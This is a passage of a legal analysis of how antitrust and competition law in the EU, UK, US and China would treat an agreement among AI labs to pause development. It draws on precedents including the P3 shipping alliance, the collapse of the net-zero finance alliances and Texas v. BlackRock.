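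A licence condition can be as strong as an order or not much stronger than a request. If a lab needed a federal licence to train any large model, and the licence required it to stop when an evaluator reported a dangerous capability, the lab would have no lawful way to continue training after such a report. If the licence only gave faster access to government data centres, the lab could give up that advantage and keep competing. Hong Kong's approval system resembled a licence condition, but Cathay could not show that the system left airlines no alternative.

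The UK result is less certain than the EU one. UK courts and the CMA must generally follow older EU rulings on compulsion, but that duty does not cover the General Court's 2022 ruling, which applied the defence to non-EU law. The Competition Act also excludes agreements that firms make to comply with a legal requirement, but only a requirement under law in force in the UK, so an American order would not qualify. A British court would probably still accept that a lab had not acted freely if the order left it no choice. Labs that wanted more certainty could ask a minister for an exclusion order.

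China's response is the hardest to predict. The ministry's position in the vitamin C case suggests that China believes a government's order should protect its exporters, and labs could cite that position to SAMR. But SAMR's preliminary view that Nvidia acted unfairly by obeying American export controls suggests that it may not accept an American order as an excuse when Chinese customers are harmed. The Nvidia case concerned merger conditions, so it is not a precedent on cartels. Unlike the export controls, a pause would also treat Chinese customers like everyone else.

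American labs would need a statute or a valid regulation to protect them under US law. Officials' approval did not protect the oil companies in 1940, and relying on a president's speech at a summit would be no safer for a lab.

### Orders staged to protect firms

If an order protects firms, a government could issue one just to shield them. Transnational Litigation Blog calls the 2021 ruling a "get out of jail free card" for foreign price fixers. Washington could issue such an order to shield US labs. The labs might write Agreement B themselves, ask a friendly official to turn it into an order, and tell the Commission they had no choice.

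The objection is strongest for export cartels. China's vitamin C makers could charge Americans more, and the Chinese government had little reason to mind. An American order to pause AI development would deprive American customers of new models too, and might slow the American economy. A government has less reason to stage an order when much of the harm falls on its own voters. It could still be tempted if the leading labs were important political allies, especially if the order let them keep selling their existing models while stopping newcomers from catching up.

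To help detect a staged order, courts can check whether the government issued it before the labs coordinated, whether it carries real penalties, and whether it binds developers that had no part in drafting it. A letter that appears only after an investigation opens should count for little. The American requirement of good faith is a further check, because a firm can hardly complain of a conflict it arranged to escape the law.

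Asking for an order is not in itself bad faith, though. Amodei has publicly asked Congress for a law that would control the pace of development. If Congress debated such a law, changed it and passed it, the labs would have helped cause the restriction without controlling its terms. Under EU law, the main question seems to be whether the firms kept any freedom to compete, so a law that left them none should protect them even if they had lobbied for it. That result is reasonable because voters can hold a legislature, unlike four chief executives, responsible for a bad pause.

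The courts should be much more suspicious if officials approve the labs' terms unchanged and let the labs release themselves from the pause whenever they like. The order is then binding in form, but the labs still decide among themselves how much to compete.

### Orders that do not mention Europe

The US government might issue a genuine order that covers only the United States. It could forbid the four labs from training more powerful models in American data centres or releasing them to American customers, without mentioning Europe. A joint promise to withhold finished models from European customers would then still be the labs' own choice, as would any other part of their agreement that the order didn't require.

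A lab can avoid this problem without releasing a dangerous model in Europe. Article 101 forbids rivals from agreeing to withhold their models, but it does not generally require any of them to sell one. Each lab could decide alone to extend the pause to its European customers, as long as it did not first check what its rivals would do. This pause would be less reliable than an agreed one, since any lab could change its mind.

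The same point affects how a government should write the order. The vitamin C exporters had an apparent conflict because Chinese law, as the ministry described it, required them to *coordinate*. An order that tells each lab separately to stop training does not conflict with Article 101, because a lab can stop without agreeing anything with its rivals. The labs would then not need to excuse an agreement by proving compulsion. An order that told them to meet and work out a common pause would create an avoidable conflict.

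Washington could instead extend the order to sales abroad, as it does with export controls. That would close the gap for Europe, but the US government would then be deciding which models Europeans could buy. American authorities have been wary of accepting this from other governments. Under their 1995 guidelines, which they replaced in 2017, the compulsion defence normally applied only to conduct that firms could carry out entirely inside the country that compelled it. If an EU court adopted that limit, an American order could protect a lab that stopped training in Texas more easily than one that joined others in withholding a finished model from customers in Germany.

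## The P3 shipping alliance: authorities that disagreed

In 2014 the world's three largest container lines wanted to share their ships. American and European authorities let the plan proceed, but China prohibited it and the lines gave it up. Governments seldom order rivals to coordinate, and it is more common for one authority to allow a plan that another forbids, as happened here.

### The plan and its American and European reviews

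Maersk of Denmark, MSC of Switzerland and CMA CGM of France signed the agreement, known as the P3 Network, in October 2013. They would pool the ships they ran between Asia and Europe, across the Pacific and across the Atlantic. Each line would keep selling space to its own customers at its own prices. A jointly owned centre, set up as a partnership in England and Wales, would manage the ships day to day, cancel sailings, dispose of unused space and divide the costs.

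In the United States the plan went to the Federal Maritime Commission (FMC), which regulates shipping to and from American ports. Shipping lines file such agreements with the FMC, and those that take effect are immune from US antitrust law. The FMC can go to court to stop an agreement that would unreasonably raise costs or cut services by reducing competition. Cozen O'Connor's *A New Era For Vessel Sharing Agreements* (2014) reports that the FMC voted 4–1 on 20 March 2014 to let P3 take effect four days later. The FMC's announcement, reprinted in Professional Mariner's *U.S. approves P3 Network vessel sharing agreement* (2014), names Commissioner Lidinsky as the dissenter.

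On routes serving the United States, the three lines therefore had immunity for the joint operations themselves, which is more protection than Amodei requested for the AI labs.

On 3 June the European Commission told the lines it would not open an antitrust investigation and had closed its file, as Marine Link reported. Closing a file is weaker than approval because the Commission can return to an agreement later, but the lines were ready to go ahead on that basis.

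### China's prohibition

China's Ministry of Commerce, which then reviewed mergers, prohibited P3 on 17 June 2014 (MOFCOM 2014). It treated the joint centre as a "concentration", which covers mergers and other deals that transfer control of a business.

The ministry considered only routes that called at Chinese ports, so it set the Atlantic aside. On the Pacific it found strong competitors and a fairly fragmented market. It objected over the route between Asia and Europe, where Maersk had 20.6 per cent of capacity, MSC 15.2 per cent and CMA CGM 10.9 per cent, for a total of 46.7 per cent. Authorities often measure concentration by adding the squares of all the companies' percentage shares. Counting the three lines as one company raised that sum from about 890 to about 2,240.

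Much depended on whether to count the P3 lines as one. In an ordinary shipping alliance, the members swap space on each other's ships, pay their own running costs and cancel sailings by mutual agreement. MOFCOM thought the P3 centre would take over so many of these decisions that the lines would form a "compact association" of a different nature. It expected them to use their greater power against customers, squeeze smaller lines and push ports into accepting lower fees. The lines offered several sets of remedies, the last on 9 June, but the ministry found that the final offer lacked a proper legal basis and convincing evidence. It also found that the lines had proved neither that the benefits clearly outweighed the harm nor that the plan served the public interest.

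Some American lawyers suspected other motives. Jones Day's *Antitrust Alert* (2014) read the decision as a sign that the ministry would act when Chinese companies' interests were at stake, even if those companies competed with the merging parties. Skadden (2014) described a familiar practice of weighing national economic concerns alongside competition. The decision partly supports both views. Lower port fees hurt Chinese ports but may make shipping cheaper, and a smaller line can lose business to a better network without any customer being worse off. Still, joint control of nearly half the capacity on a major trade route would worry even an authority with no shipping industry to protect.

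William Doyle, a commissioner at the Federal Maritime Commission (FMC), gave a simpler explanation in *Commissioner Doyle on P3 Final Decision*. He said that MOFCOM had held to a threshold of 30 per cent for control of a trade route. But in July 2014 Maersk and MSC, which together had 35.8 per cent of Asia–Europe capacity, announced a ten-year alliance without CMA CGM. SAFETY4SEA's *A 10 year Vessel Sharing Agreement* reports that the FMC's clearance in October was the last approval they needed. Unlike P3, this alliance had no jointly owned centre with power to run the ships, so MOFCOM had probably objected to P3's centre as well as its size.

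The P3 partners dropped the whole plan, including the parts to which China had not objected. Maersk (2014) announced on the day of China's decision that the partners had stopped all preparatory work. The abandoned plan included the Atlantic routes, which touch no Chinese port.

### How far the comparison with AI labs goes

The three authorities faced different questions. The FMC was concerned with American trade, so it never had to assess the route that decided the case in China. The European Commission and MOFCOM both had reason to care about that route, but they applied different kinds of law.

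China used merger control, under which companies must notify certain deals and wait for approval. The ministry could block the alliance simply by refusing approval, though it rarely did this. According to Mondaq, it had reviewed about 800 deals since 2008, attaching conditions to 23 and prohibiting only one before P3, Coca-Cola's 2009 bid for a juice maker.

Agreement B would probably need no such approval, because the labs create no joint business and an evaluator that reports test results does not run their companies. SAMR, which has since taken over merger review, would have to open a cartel case instead, and the labs could still pause while it investigated. They would lose that advantage if they set up a joint company to allocate computing power or approve each lab's training runs, because that company would be much more like the P3 centre.

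China also has less commercial leverage over the leading American labs, which barely sell in mainland China, than over container lines, which need Chinese ports on the Asia–Europe route. The EU is a closer parallel because the labs have millions of customers there, but the Commission cannot make rivals wait for its approval before they carry out an ordinary agreement.

### What the cooperation agreements require

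Regulators had discussed the shipping alliances before they disagreed about P3. In December 2013 the FMC hosted a meeting in Washington with the European Commission and China's transport ministry. However, China's commerce ministry was responsible for the country's decision on P3.

Competition authorities have more formal ways of dealing with each other. The fullest are in two agreements between the EU and the United States. The *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America*, which the US government and the European Commission signed in September 1991, requires each side to notify the other when its enforcement may affect the other's important interests, and to consult promptly if asked.

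The 1991 agreement provides for two forms of comity. Under traditional comity, an authority considering a case takes the other side's important interests into account and may hold back. Under positive comity, an authority asks its counterpart to act against conduct in the counterpart's own territory. The counterpart must consider the request but may refuse it.

For traditional comity, the agreement lists six factors:

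- how much of the conduct took place in each territory
- whether the companies meant to affect people in the territory of the authority bringing the case
- how serious the effects are on each side
- whether enforcement would defeat reasonable expectations
- how far enforcement would conflict with the other side's laws or stated economic policies
- how it would affect the other side's own enforcement against the same companies

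Agreement B does fairly well on this list. Most of the conduct takes place in the United States, and the labs are not trying to exploit Europeans. But the effects in Europe are serious, and the factor about stated policies depends on the US government's position. A Commission case would conflict with American policy if Congress had passed a waiver to encourage safety pauses, but not if the president had just called limits on AI a conspiracy. Even if the agreement did well overall, the Commission would only have to consider American interests, and only as far as its own laws and interests allowed.

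In 2001 the US Department of Justice accepted General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, subject to conditions. The European Commission had worked with the department on the case but prohibited the deal.

The 1998 *Agreement between the European Communities and the Government of the United States* added detail on positive comity, in which one authority asks the other to act. The requesting authority will normally suspend its own case if the conduct does not directly and substantially harm its consumers, or if the conduct happens mainly in the other territory and is mainly aimed there. The other authority must put adequate resources into the case and report on its progress. FTC chairman Robert Pitofsky welcomed the agreement as a recognition that open markets need cooperation between enforcers.

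The best-known request came in 1997, when the Justice Department asked the Commission to look into whether European airlines were favouring Amadeus, a reservation system that some of them owned, over its American rival Sabre. The Commission did so, and in 2000 Air France agreed to treat Sabre on equal terms.

Positive comity would be of little use against a pause. An authority can act only under its own law, so if Congress had exempted Agreement B, the American agencies could not act on a request from the Commission. The presumption in favour of waiting would not apply either, since millions of European customers would directly lose access to new models.

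The other arrangements require less of authorities. In 2014 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted a recommendation on cooperation in competition cases. Under it, an authority should give "full and sympathetic consideration" to another country's concerns while keeping its freedom to decide. The recommendation is not binding, and China is not an OECD member.

The UK left the EU–US agreements when it left the EU. Under its trade agreement with the EU, the two sides' authorities must try to cooperate where possible and appropriate, and negotiations on a more detailed competition agreement finished in October 2024. In 2020 the CMA also joined a framework with the American, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand authorities, mainly for sharing information and helping with investigations. China relies largely on memorandums of understanding, including one that its authorities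 signed with the American agencies in 2011. These memorandums provide for contact and information exchange but don't require an authority to refrain from enforcement. None of the arrangements, binding or not, lets one authority veto another's decision.

### Permission, orders and bans on compliance

P3 involved the mildest kind of conflict between legal systems, in which one state permits what another forbids. The shipping lines could comply with every country's law by not forming the alliance. An American waiver for AI labs would create the same situation in Europe.

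The conflict is sharper if one state orders what another forbids. If Washington ordered a lab to agree a common pause and Brussels prohibited it, the lab could not obey both, which is why the compulsion defence exists. Comity may also help a defendant in US courts, as in the vitamin C litigation.

Sometimes a state goes further and uses a blocking statute to forbid companies to comply with another state's law or decision. Suppose a Chinese developer joined the pledge in Agreement C, the Commission ordered the signatories to end the pause, and Beijing forbade the developer to obey. The developer would then risk a penalty from one side for obeying the other, even if it no longer cared whether the pause continued. This conflict arises only if the blocking statute covers competition decisions.

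A 1996 EU regulation forbids European companies to comply with foreign laws listed in an annex, and lets them recover damages caused by those laws. The listed laws are American sanctions on countries such as Cuba and Iran. The annex currently includes no antitrust law, so the regulation would not excuse a European developer that ignored an American court's order in a case like *Buist*.

The UK kept a version of that regulation after Brexit and also has the Protection of Trading Interests Act. Under the Act, a minister can forbid people who do business in the UK from complying with a foreign measure that regulates international trade, applies outside the country that imposed it and threatens British trading interests. Ministers used it against US antitrust measures in 1983, during a dispute over the collapse of the British airline Laker Airways.

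The British power could matter to a pause. If a minister had excluded Agreement B from the Chapter I prohibition and an American court then ordered the labs to end it, the minister could try to forbid Google DeepMind's London staff from complying. Google might not welcome this protection, because it would face conflicting orders from the minister and the court.

### China's 2026 rules

China has recently gone furthest in resisting foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction. It created a blocking mechanism in 2021, and in April 2026 the State Council issued broader rules against "improper" extraterritorial jurisdiction. Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) reports that the rules cover foreign actions that violate international law and harm China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or the lawful rights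 of Chinese citizens and organisations.

That wording extends beyond sanctions. White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* describes the rules as covering foreign laws, regulations and enforcement actions, and Zheng, Ying and colleagues mention foreign court orders and other regulatory measures. A European Commission fine on a Chinese AI developer could therefore fall under the rules if the Chinese authorities decided it was improper. China Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations to Systematize Framework Against Foreign Extraterritorial Overreach* (2026) lists the tools for countering such measures, including injunctions against carrying them out, a "malicious entity list" and claims for compensation.

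In practice, China has so far targeted sanctions. According to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026), the commerce ministry issued its first blocking order in May under the 2021 rules, forbidding anyone in China to implement American sanctions against five independent oil refineries. It is hard to say how the newer rules will work. Debevoise (2026) notes that they leave several key terms undefined, and the European Chamber of Commerce in China, quoted by the South China Morning Post, complained of "broad scope, vague language and wide discretion".

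Beijing would find it awkward to use the rules against an ordinary cartel decision, because its own Anti-Monopoly Law also reaches conduct abroad, with fewer stated limits than EU law. It could more comfortably object to an American law that enforced a pause on everyone, for instance by punishing foreign cloud companies that let Chinese labs keep training. Such a law would resemble the sanctions and export controls that the rules were mainly written to resist.

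The United States has no general statute that forbids compliance with foreign competition decisions. A lab fined by the European Commission therefore could not cite one as a reason not to comply, though the president might be sympathetic to the lab.

### The transatlantic dispute over technology rules

In 2026 the American government was already fighting the European Commission over its treatment of American technology companies. The main American target was the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that imposes special duties on the largest platforms. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative's office had threatened to retaliate against European service companies. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* quotes the office's complaint about "discriminatory and harassing lawsuits, taxes, fines, and directives".

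The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said in April that Washington was discussing the DMA with the Commission "really for the first time ever", according to ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026). In June the European Parliament approved a trade deal with the United States by 440 votes to 151. Stan's *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now* (2026) observed that the deal left open whether the EU's technology rules would survive American pressure.

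The dispute worsened in July. Twenty-five members of Congress asked President Trump to consider trade investigations into the EU's rules (Foo, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*, 2026). On 23 July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA for steering users of its search engine and app store towards its own services. The US government said the fine put the trade deal in jeopardy (Euronews, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*, 2026). The next day Trump announced an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. He accused Europe of "ROBBING" American companies (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026).

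Tariffs on European goods came up again in November, in a case separate from the one Trump announced over technology fines. USTR (2026) found that 14 economies had unfairly built up excess manufacturing capacity, and it proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods (Financial News, 2026).

Teresa Ribera, the Commission's executive vice-president for competition, rejected changing European rules to avoid conflict with Washington. Speaking in Madrid on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, she supported dialogue but said it did not mean giving way because something suited the other side better. RTP's *Bruxelas não pode ceder nas regras para gigantes tecnológicos e IA* (2026) reports that she also wanted an international understanding on AI, with transparent and safe regulation, competitive markets and developers who are accountable for what they build.

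Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, was more conciliatory. In AFP's *Europe, US closer than they look on tech rules* (2026), she played down the differences with the US, arguing that American courts end up policing much the same conduct. Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust*, also saw the two sides moving closer on AI governance, but thought political hostility was hindering even technical cooperation. Scott traces much of the European distrust to the American attempt to take Greenland in early 2026. By late November, several EU leaders were open to a confrontation with Trump over a digital tax, according to Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026).

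### Whether comity could work for AI safety

The quarrel over the DMA does not directly show that comity has failed. The 1991 agreement covers the competition laws it names and any others that both sides agree to add, and the DMA, adopted three decades later, is not among the named laws. A case against Agreement B under Article 101 would fall within the 1991 agreement, so the duties to notify and consult would apply even if the two governments had almost stopped talking about Google.

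The larger obstacle is that the US government would have to ask the Commission not to act against a pause. In autumn 2026 the administration was dismissing the labs' request for an exemption, so it was unlikely to argue that a pause was an important American interest. If it changed its mind, Commission officials would hear another demand to leave American technology companies alone, this time on behalf of companies that had agreed to stop competing. Evidence from an independent evaluator would help distinguish the request from the complaints about fines, as would European involvement in deciding when a pause began and ended.

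Ribera's position leaves room for the Commission to accept a short pause under outside control for the sake of safe AI, though the Commission's concern about concentrated power would make it wary of a pause that the four leading labs ran themselves. If it came to think the pause was justified, it could decline to open a case on its own judgment, as it did with P3. Comity has most to add when the two sides still disagree, but even then the comity agreements require little more than considering the other side's views.

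But an early hearing could be valuable. Agreement B limits a pause to six months, while competition cases often take years, so consultations that started after the trigger might outlast the pause. The American agencies could instead show the draft to the Commission and the CMA before the labs signed it, and ask which terms they would object to. The authorities could still bring a case later, and customers could sue, but the labs would have a chance to remove a term such as a joint ban on releasing finished models before it became evidence against them. SAMR would be harder to include, because any assurance it gave would depend on relations between Beijing and Washington as well as on the draft.

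## The net-zero finance alliances: collapse under antitrust pressure

The P3 lines gave up their alliance after China formally prohibited it, but legal risk can also break up an agreement that no court or authority has condemned. Between 2023 and 2025, it helped break up three alliances, one each of insurers, banks and asset managers. Their members had promised to help bring greenhouse gas emissions to net zero, the point at which people add no more of these gases to the atmosphere than they remove. Officials in Republican-led American states said such promises might break antitrust law. Two of the alliances closed, and the third suspended its work and came back with a weaker promise.

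### The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance

Eight European insurers and reinsurers, including AXA, Allianz and Munich Re, launched the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance, convened by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), on 11 July 2021. Each member promised to bring the emissions of the activities it insured to net zero by 2050. The organisers knew competition law might be a problem, and UNEP (2021) announced that members would set their targets individually, in cooperation with competition authorities. But in the same announcement the UN's climate envoy, Mark Carney, predicted that the alliance would ultimately make insurance conditional on clients having credible plans to reach net zero, which an oil company could call a boycott.

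By January 2023 the alliance had 29 members with around 15 per cent of the world's insurance premiums, according to Slaughter and May. That month UNEP announced that the alliance required existing members to set at least one target by 31 July 2023 and at least three by 31 July 2024. The targets covered emissions, work with clients and insurance for the transition to net zero.

Twenty-three state attorneys general wrote to the alliance's members on 15 May 2023. In the letter, which the Kentucky Attorney General (2023) signed and published, they argued that jointly imposing climate conditions on customers might be an illegal boycott, and that the resulting cuts in output would raise energy prices. The alliance called its protocol non-binding and left members free to act independently, but the attorneys general called such disclaimers meaningless. They also cited state insurance laws that let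 insurers vary their terms only for reasons of risk or expense. The letter was a request for documents and information by 15 June, not a lawsuit.

Munich Re had already left on 31 March, citing "material antitrust risks", and Zurich had followed. By 2 June, another 12 of the remaining 28 members had left, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, *Breakup of Insurers’ Climate Coalition Driven by U.S. Regulation Fears* (2023). In July the alliance dropped every obligation to set or publish targets, which led a climate campaigner quoted by Insurance Times (2023) to call it "an empty shell". The change did not save the alliance, which had 11 members at the last count, down from 30, according to Insurance Insider's *FIT for purpose*.

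UNEP closed the alliance on 25 April 2024 and replaced it with a discussion forum. The forum has 19 insurers as founding participants, and 16 insurance regulators and 11 academic and civil society organisations advise them in separate groups (UNEP, 2024). The insurers no longer have to set targets or report on them each year, according to *Global Insurers' Climate Alliance Relaunches After Member Exodus* (Jessop, 2024). They work on methods, such as how to measure emissions and draw up a transition plan. The forum has its own team of competition lawyers, and its chairman told Dyson (2024) that it was an "even safer space" for climate work than the old alliance.

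### The banks and the asset managers

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 with 43 banks and had 143 by March 2024. Members promised to align their lending and investments with net zero by 2050 and to set targets for 2030. In October 2022, 19 state attorneys general demanded documents about the alliance from the six largest American banks. All six stayed for another two years, then left between 6 December 2024 and 7 January 2025, shortly after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Canadian and Japanese banks followed.

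The banking alliance also tried to loosen its rules. Jessop describes a proposal from early 2024 under which banks would disclose more about their climate commitments without having to coordinate. In April 2025 the remaining members voted to relax the requirement to align with a 1.5°C limit on global warming, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS left that summer. On 3 October the alliance announced that it was closing immediately, though its guidance on setting targets would stay public.

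The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative started in December 2020 with 30 firms and grew to more than 325. Signatories promised to use their influence as shareholders in line with an ambition to reach net-zero emissions by 2050 across all the assets they managed. Vanguard left in December 2022. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left on 9 January 2025, telling clients that membership had caused confusion about its practices and brought legal inquiries from public officials. Four days later the initiative suspended its activities and took its list of signatories offline. In October 2025 it published a looser commitment for its relaunch that left out the shared 2050 goal.

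All three organisations tried to reduce their legal risk by making their requirements optional. This makes it harder to show that members have agreed to restrict anything, but it also gives members less reason to belong.

### Texas v. BlackRock

Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street on 27 November 2024, and two more states joined in January. They alleged that the three asset managers had agreed to use their shares in nine competing coal companies to make those companies produce less coal. Together the three owned about 25 to 34 per cent of seven of the companies, and about 8 and 11 per cent of the other two.

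The states pointed to what the asset managers said and did after joining climate initiatives. BlackRock and State Street had voted against some coal company directors over inadequate climate disclosures, and Vanguard had held meetings with several of the companies. According to the states, the price of thermal coal, which power stations burn, rose 25.5 per cent between 2019 and 2022 while the companies' output fell 19.2 per cent. In the South Powder River Basin, a coal-mining region, the listed companies cut output 18.2 per cent while privately held companies raised theirs 6.1 per cent.

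That last contrast is probably the states' best evidence, since the private companies faced similar prices but did not have these shareholders. The asset managers replied that output should be measured from 2020, because the pandemic had cut it that year, and that it had risen since. Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc* also records BlackRock's argument that power stations had been buying less coal for years.

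The Department of Justice and the FTC supported the states in a statement of interest on 22 May 2025. Mintz (2026) quotes the department calling it the agencies' first formal statement in federal court on the antitrust implications of common shareholdings. US law has a safe harbour for people who buy shares only as an investment. The agencies said this safe harbour protects most index funds and ordinary advice on how to run a company, but not the use of shares in competitors to encourage market-wide cuts in output, according to MLex's *US DOJ, FTC file statement of interest over antitrust safe harbors* (2025).

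### What the court decided

On 1 August 2025 the court let all the antitrust claims continue and dismissed only three claims under other state laws. A&O Shearman's *Eastern District Of Texas Denies Motion To Dismiss Coordinated Stewardship Complaint* describes this as the first significant test of the states' theory. But the test was easy to pass. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025) explains that a judge at this stage must assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true.

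The court did not find that the asset managers had agreed on anything, that they had caused coal output to fall, or that a climate alliance was unlawful. It said it was not suggesting that the initiatives were themselves the venue of an illegal agreement.

Four parts of its reasoning matter for AI labs:

- Joining a climate initiative was not direct evidence of a conspiracy, because a signatory makes a commitment to the public and not necessarily to the other signatories.
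- The states had nevertheless made an agreement plausible through circumstantial evidence, such as BlackRock and Vanguard joining the asset managers' initiative on the same day. The court called this "a close call".
- A shared moral motive counted as evidence that the firms had conspired, and good intentions would not excuse them if they had.
- The court would judge the alleged agreement under the rule of reason, because it was an agreement among investors to put pressure on producers in another industry. An agreement among the producers themselves to cut output would be illegal per se.

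The point about moral motives is awkward for anyone who wants to cooperate on safety. The plaintiffs suing the AI labs could argue that executives who publicly say they fear the same catastrophe had a shared reason to agree on a slowdown. That seems unfair to people who reached the same conclusion separately, and a shared belief alone should prove very little. In the Texas case, a shared belief was only one of several facts, which included similar public statements and similar action towards the coal companies.

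Vanguard settled in February 2026. It denied acting unlawfully but agreed to pay $29.5 million, a small sum for a company that manages more than $10 trillion. The other terms restrict it more. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, Vanguard promised not to urge companies to cut their carbon emissions in particular ways for five years. It will also stay out of organisations that advocate specific output or emissions targets or require members to make climate commitments. A settlement can therefore forbid cooperation that no court has found illegal. If AI labs settled on similar terms, they might have to leave any safety body that recommended limits on development.

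BlackRock and State Street kept contesting the suit, which State Street called "baseless and without merit" in Insurance Journal's *Vanguard Settles Collusion Suit for $29.5 Million* (2026). In May 2026 they were still asking the judge to remove claims about electricity prices, which they said were too remote from their conduct. Law360's *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG* reports that a Democrat won the November election for Texas attorney general, so the office leading the case will change party. The other states could continue without Texas.

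### Friendlier guidance in Europe

Meanwhile, European authorities were making it easier for competitors to cooperate on climate change. On 1 June 2023, the European Commission adopted guidelines on cooperation between competitors that included a new chapter on sustainability. Under the chapter's soft safe harbour, the Commission is unlikely to object to a common sustainability standard if firms can freely choose whether to adopt it, do not exchange unnecessary commercial information and meet several other conditions. The standard must also either have no significant effect on price or quality, or involve firms that together hold no more than 20 per cent of any affected market.

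The CMA went further in October, saying that for agreements that fight climate change, benefits to all UK consumers would count towards an exemption, not just benefits to the customers affected. It also promised not to fine firms that had discussed an agreement with it in advance and dealt with any concerns it raised.

The new guidance came too late to stop the first departures from the insurance alliance. The Commission issued its guidance two weeks after the attorneys general sent their letter, and most members had left by the time the CMA published its own. Earlier publication might not have made much difference, though. The Commission and the CMA can say how they will apply their own law, but they can't stop Utah from suing a French insurer over its American business. They also couldn't reassure insurers about the state insurance laws cited in the letter, which have nothing to do with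 competition.

Some of the insurers left after lawyers had assured them that they were not violating US antitrust law, according to Insurance Journal. Similar assurances about European law were therefore unlikely to persuade them to stay.

The CMA's approach would suit AI safety agreements well, because a pause that prevented a catastrophe would benefit everyone in Britain, not just people who pay for AI models. But the CMA's guidance covers only environmental agreements, so the labs would need it to extend this approach to safety agreements.

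### Why firms left without a judgment

A firm can have good reason to leave an alliance even if it expects to win in court. Suppose an insurer makes $300 million a year in profit in the United States and sees a 2 per cent chance that membership will cost it a year of that profit. Its expected loss is $6 million, before legal fees. If membership is worth $1 million a year to the insurer, it should leave.

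The threat from state attorneys general was more serious for insurers because American states are their main regulators, while large banks and asset managers answer mostly to federal agencies. State attorneys general had also sent threats and requests for information to the bank and asset manager alliances, but few members left those alliances in 2023. The legal theories were similar but the regulators were different, which suggests that the insurers feared the states' wider powers more than the antitrust argument. Munich Re's departure is some evidence against this. It left six weeks before the letter, and said it could stay in a similar alliance of investors because that alliance's smaller market share made the antitrust risk significantly lower.

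States could also withhold public business. Under a 2021 Texas law, state bodies may not contract with companies that the state considers hostile to fossil fuels. *How BlackRock Became Texas’ Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) describes how BlackRock lost public business under this law and stayed on the state's blacklist until summer 2025, months after leaving the asset managers' initiative. BlackRock has since worked to regain favour, partly through a $30 million gift to train Texans in the electrical trades.

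The banks' political and legal reasons for leaving are hard to separate. The first big American bank left a month after Trump's election victory and nine days after Texas sued BlackRock. The banks had withstood document requests from state officials since 2022, so something new must have changed their minds. The election probably mattered more, since the Texas lawsuit concerned shareholders' influence over coal companies and barely addressed bank lending.

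Another possible explanation is that members were only weakly committed. The insurance alliance never attracted any American insurers, and the attorneys general wrote eleven weeks before its members' first targets were due, which gave any insurer that disliked the targets an excuse to leave. Dave Jones, a former insurance regulator in California, doubted that members had been getting much out of the alliance. But if the targets had been the main problem, more members should have stayed once the alliance dropped the targets in July. And at least one departing insurer, France's SCOR, announced new limits on insuring oil and gas projects on the day it left.

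Most insurers did not explain why they left. Few members probably valued the alliances enough to accept even a small legal risk, especially from officials who could hurt them in other ways. As others left, staying also became less useful and more conspicuous. By June 2023, even firms that did very little business in the United States were leaving.

### How an AI pause compares

The alliances had dozens or hundreds of members, while Agreement B has four. A small group can agree on terms more easily, but it depends much more on each member. The insurance alliance continued for almost a year after losing more than half of its members. If one lab left Agreement B, the other three would have to pause while a direct competitor carried on, so they would probably leave as well. State officials could therefore probably end the agreement by frightening just one lab into leaving. The four labs also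 hold 80 per cent of their market in the European example used earlier, while the insurers held about 15 per cent of theirs.

The labs' legal position is worse too, because they supply the product they would restrict. In the Texas case, the court applied the more lenient rule of reason to the asset managers because they didn't mine coal. Labs that agree to stop developing models are more like coal companies that agree to close mines, and the court said an agreement of that kind between coal companies would be illegal per se. But it also said that courts should condemn a type of agreement per se only after considerable experience with it, and the labs could reply that courts have little experience with safety pauses. The insurers were in between, because they didn't produce oil but the attorneys general accused them of jointly withholding their own product from oil companies.

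A UN body convened the insurers' and the banks' alliances, and campaigners had long wanted the financial industry to act on climate change. In AI, the strongest public calls for coordinated pacing have instead come from the labs and their staff. This makes it easier for critics to suspect a commercial motive, although the asset managers faced the same suspicion in Texas, where the states alleged that they had profited from higher coal prices. The UN's role gave the insurers no more legal protection than a summit invitation would give the labs.

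Agreement B would be easier to verify and therefore, as Felstead warned, easier to challenge. Members of the insurance alliance chose their own targets and reported on their own progress, whereas Agreement B would give a plaintiff a signed contract and an evaluator's report. The Texas court's point that a public promise isn't necessarily a promise to other signatories might help the companies that made the Seoul commitments, since each sets its own thresholds, but it would help much less with Agreement C.

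Checking that labs have paused training could create a second legal problem. The Texas court let the states pursue a separate claim that the asset managers had pressed coal companies for climate disclosures that competitors could use to work out each other's future production. Labs would reveal similar information if they shared their chip-use plans with each other to prove they had stopped training. As with test results, sending the data through an independent body would reduce this risk.

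Government support is the closest parallel between the insurers' alliance and AI safety agreements. The insurers had the UN's backing and the sympathy of several regulators, including California's, but 23 other states were hostile. Federal antitrust officials had taken no public position when most of the insurers left, as S&P Global noted at the time. Two years later, under a new president, they sided with Texas. An AI lab that relied on one administration's informal encouragement would likewise risk opposition from the next.

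US states have less direct power over AI labs than over insurers, because insurers need a state licence to sell policies and labs don't need one to sell their models. But labs need land, electricity and permits for data centres, and OpenAI has built one of its largest in Abilene, Texas. A state that wanted to discourage a pause could make the next data centre harder to build.

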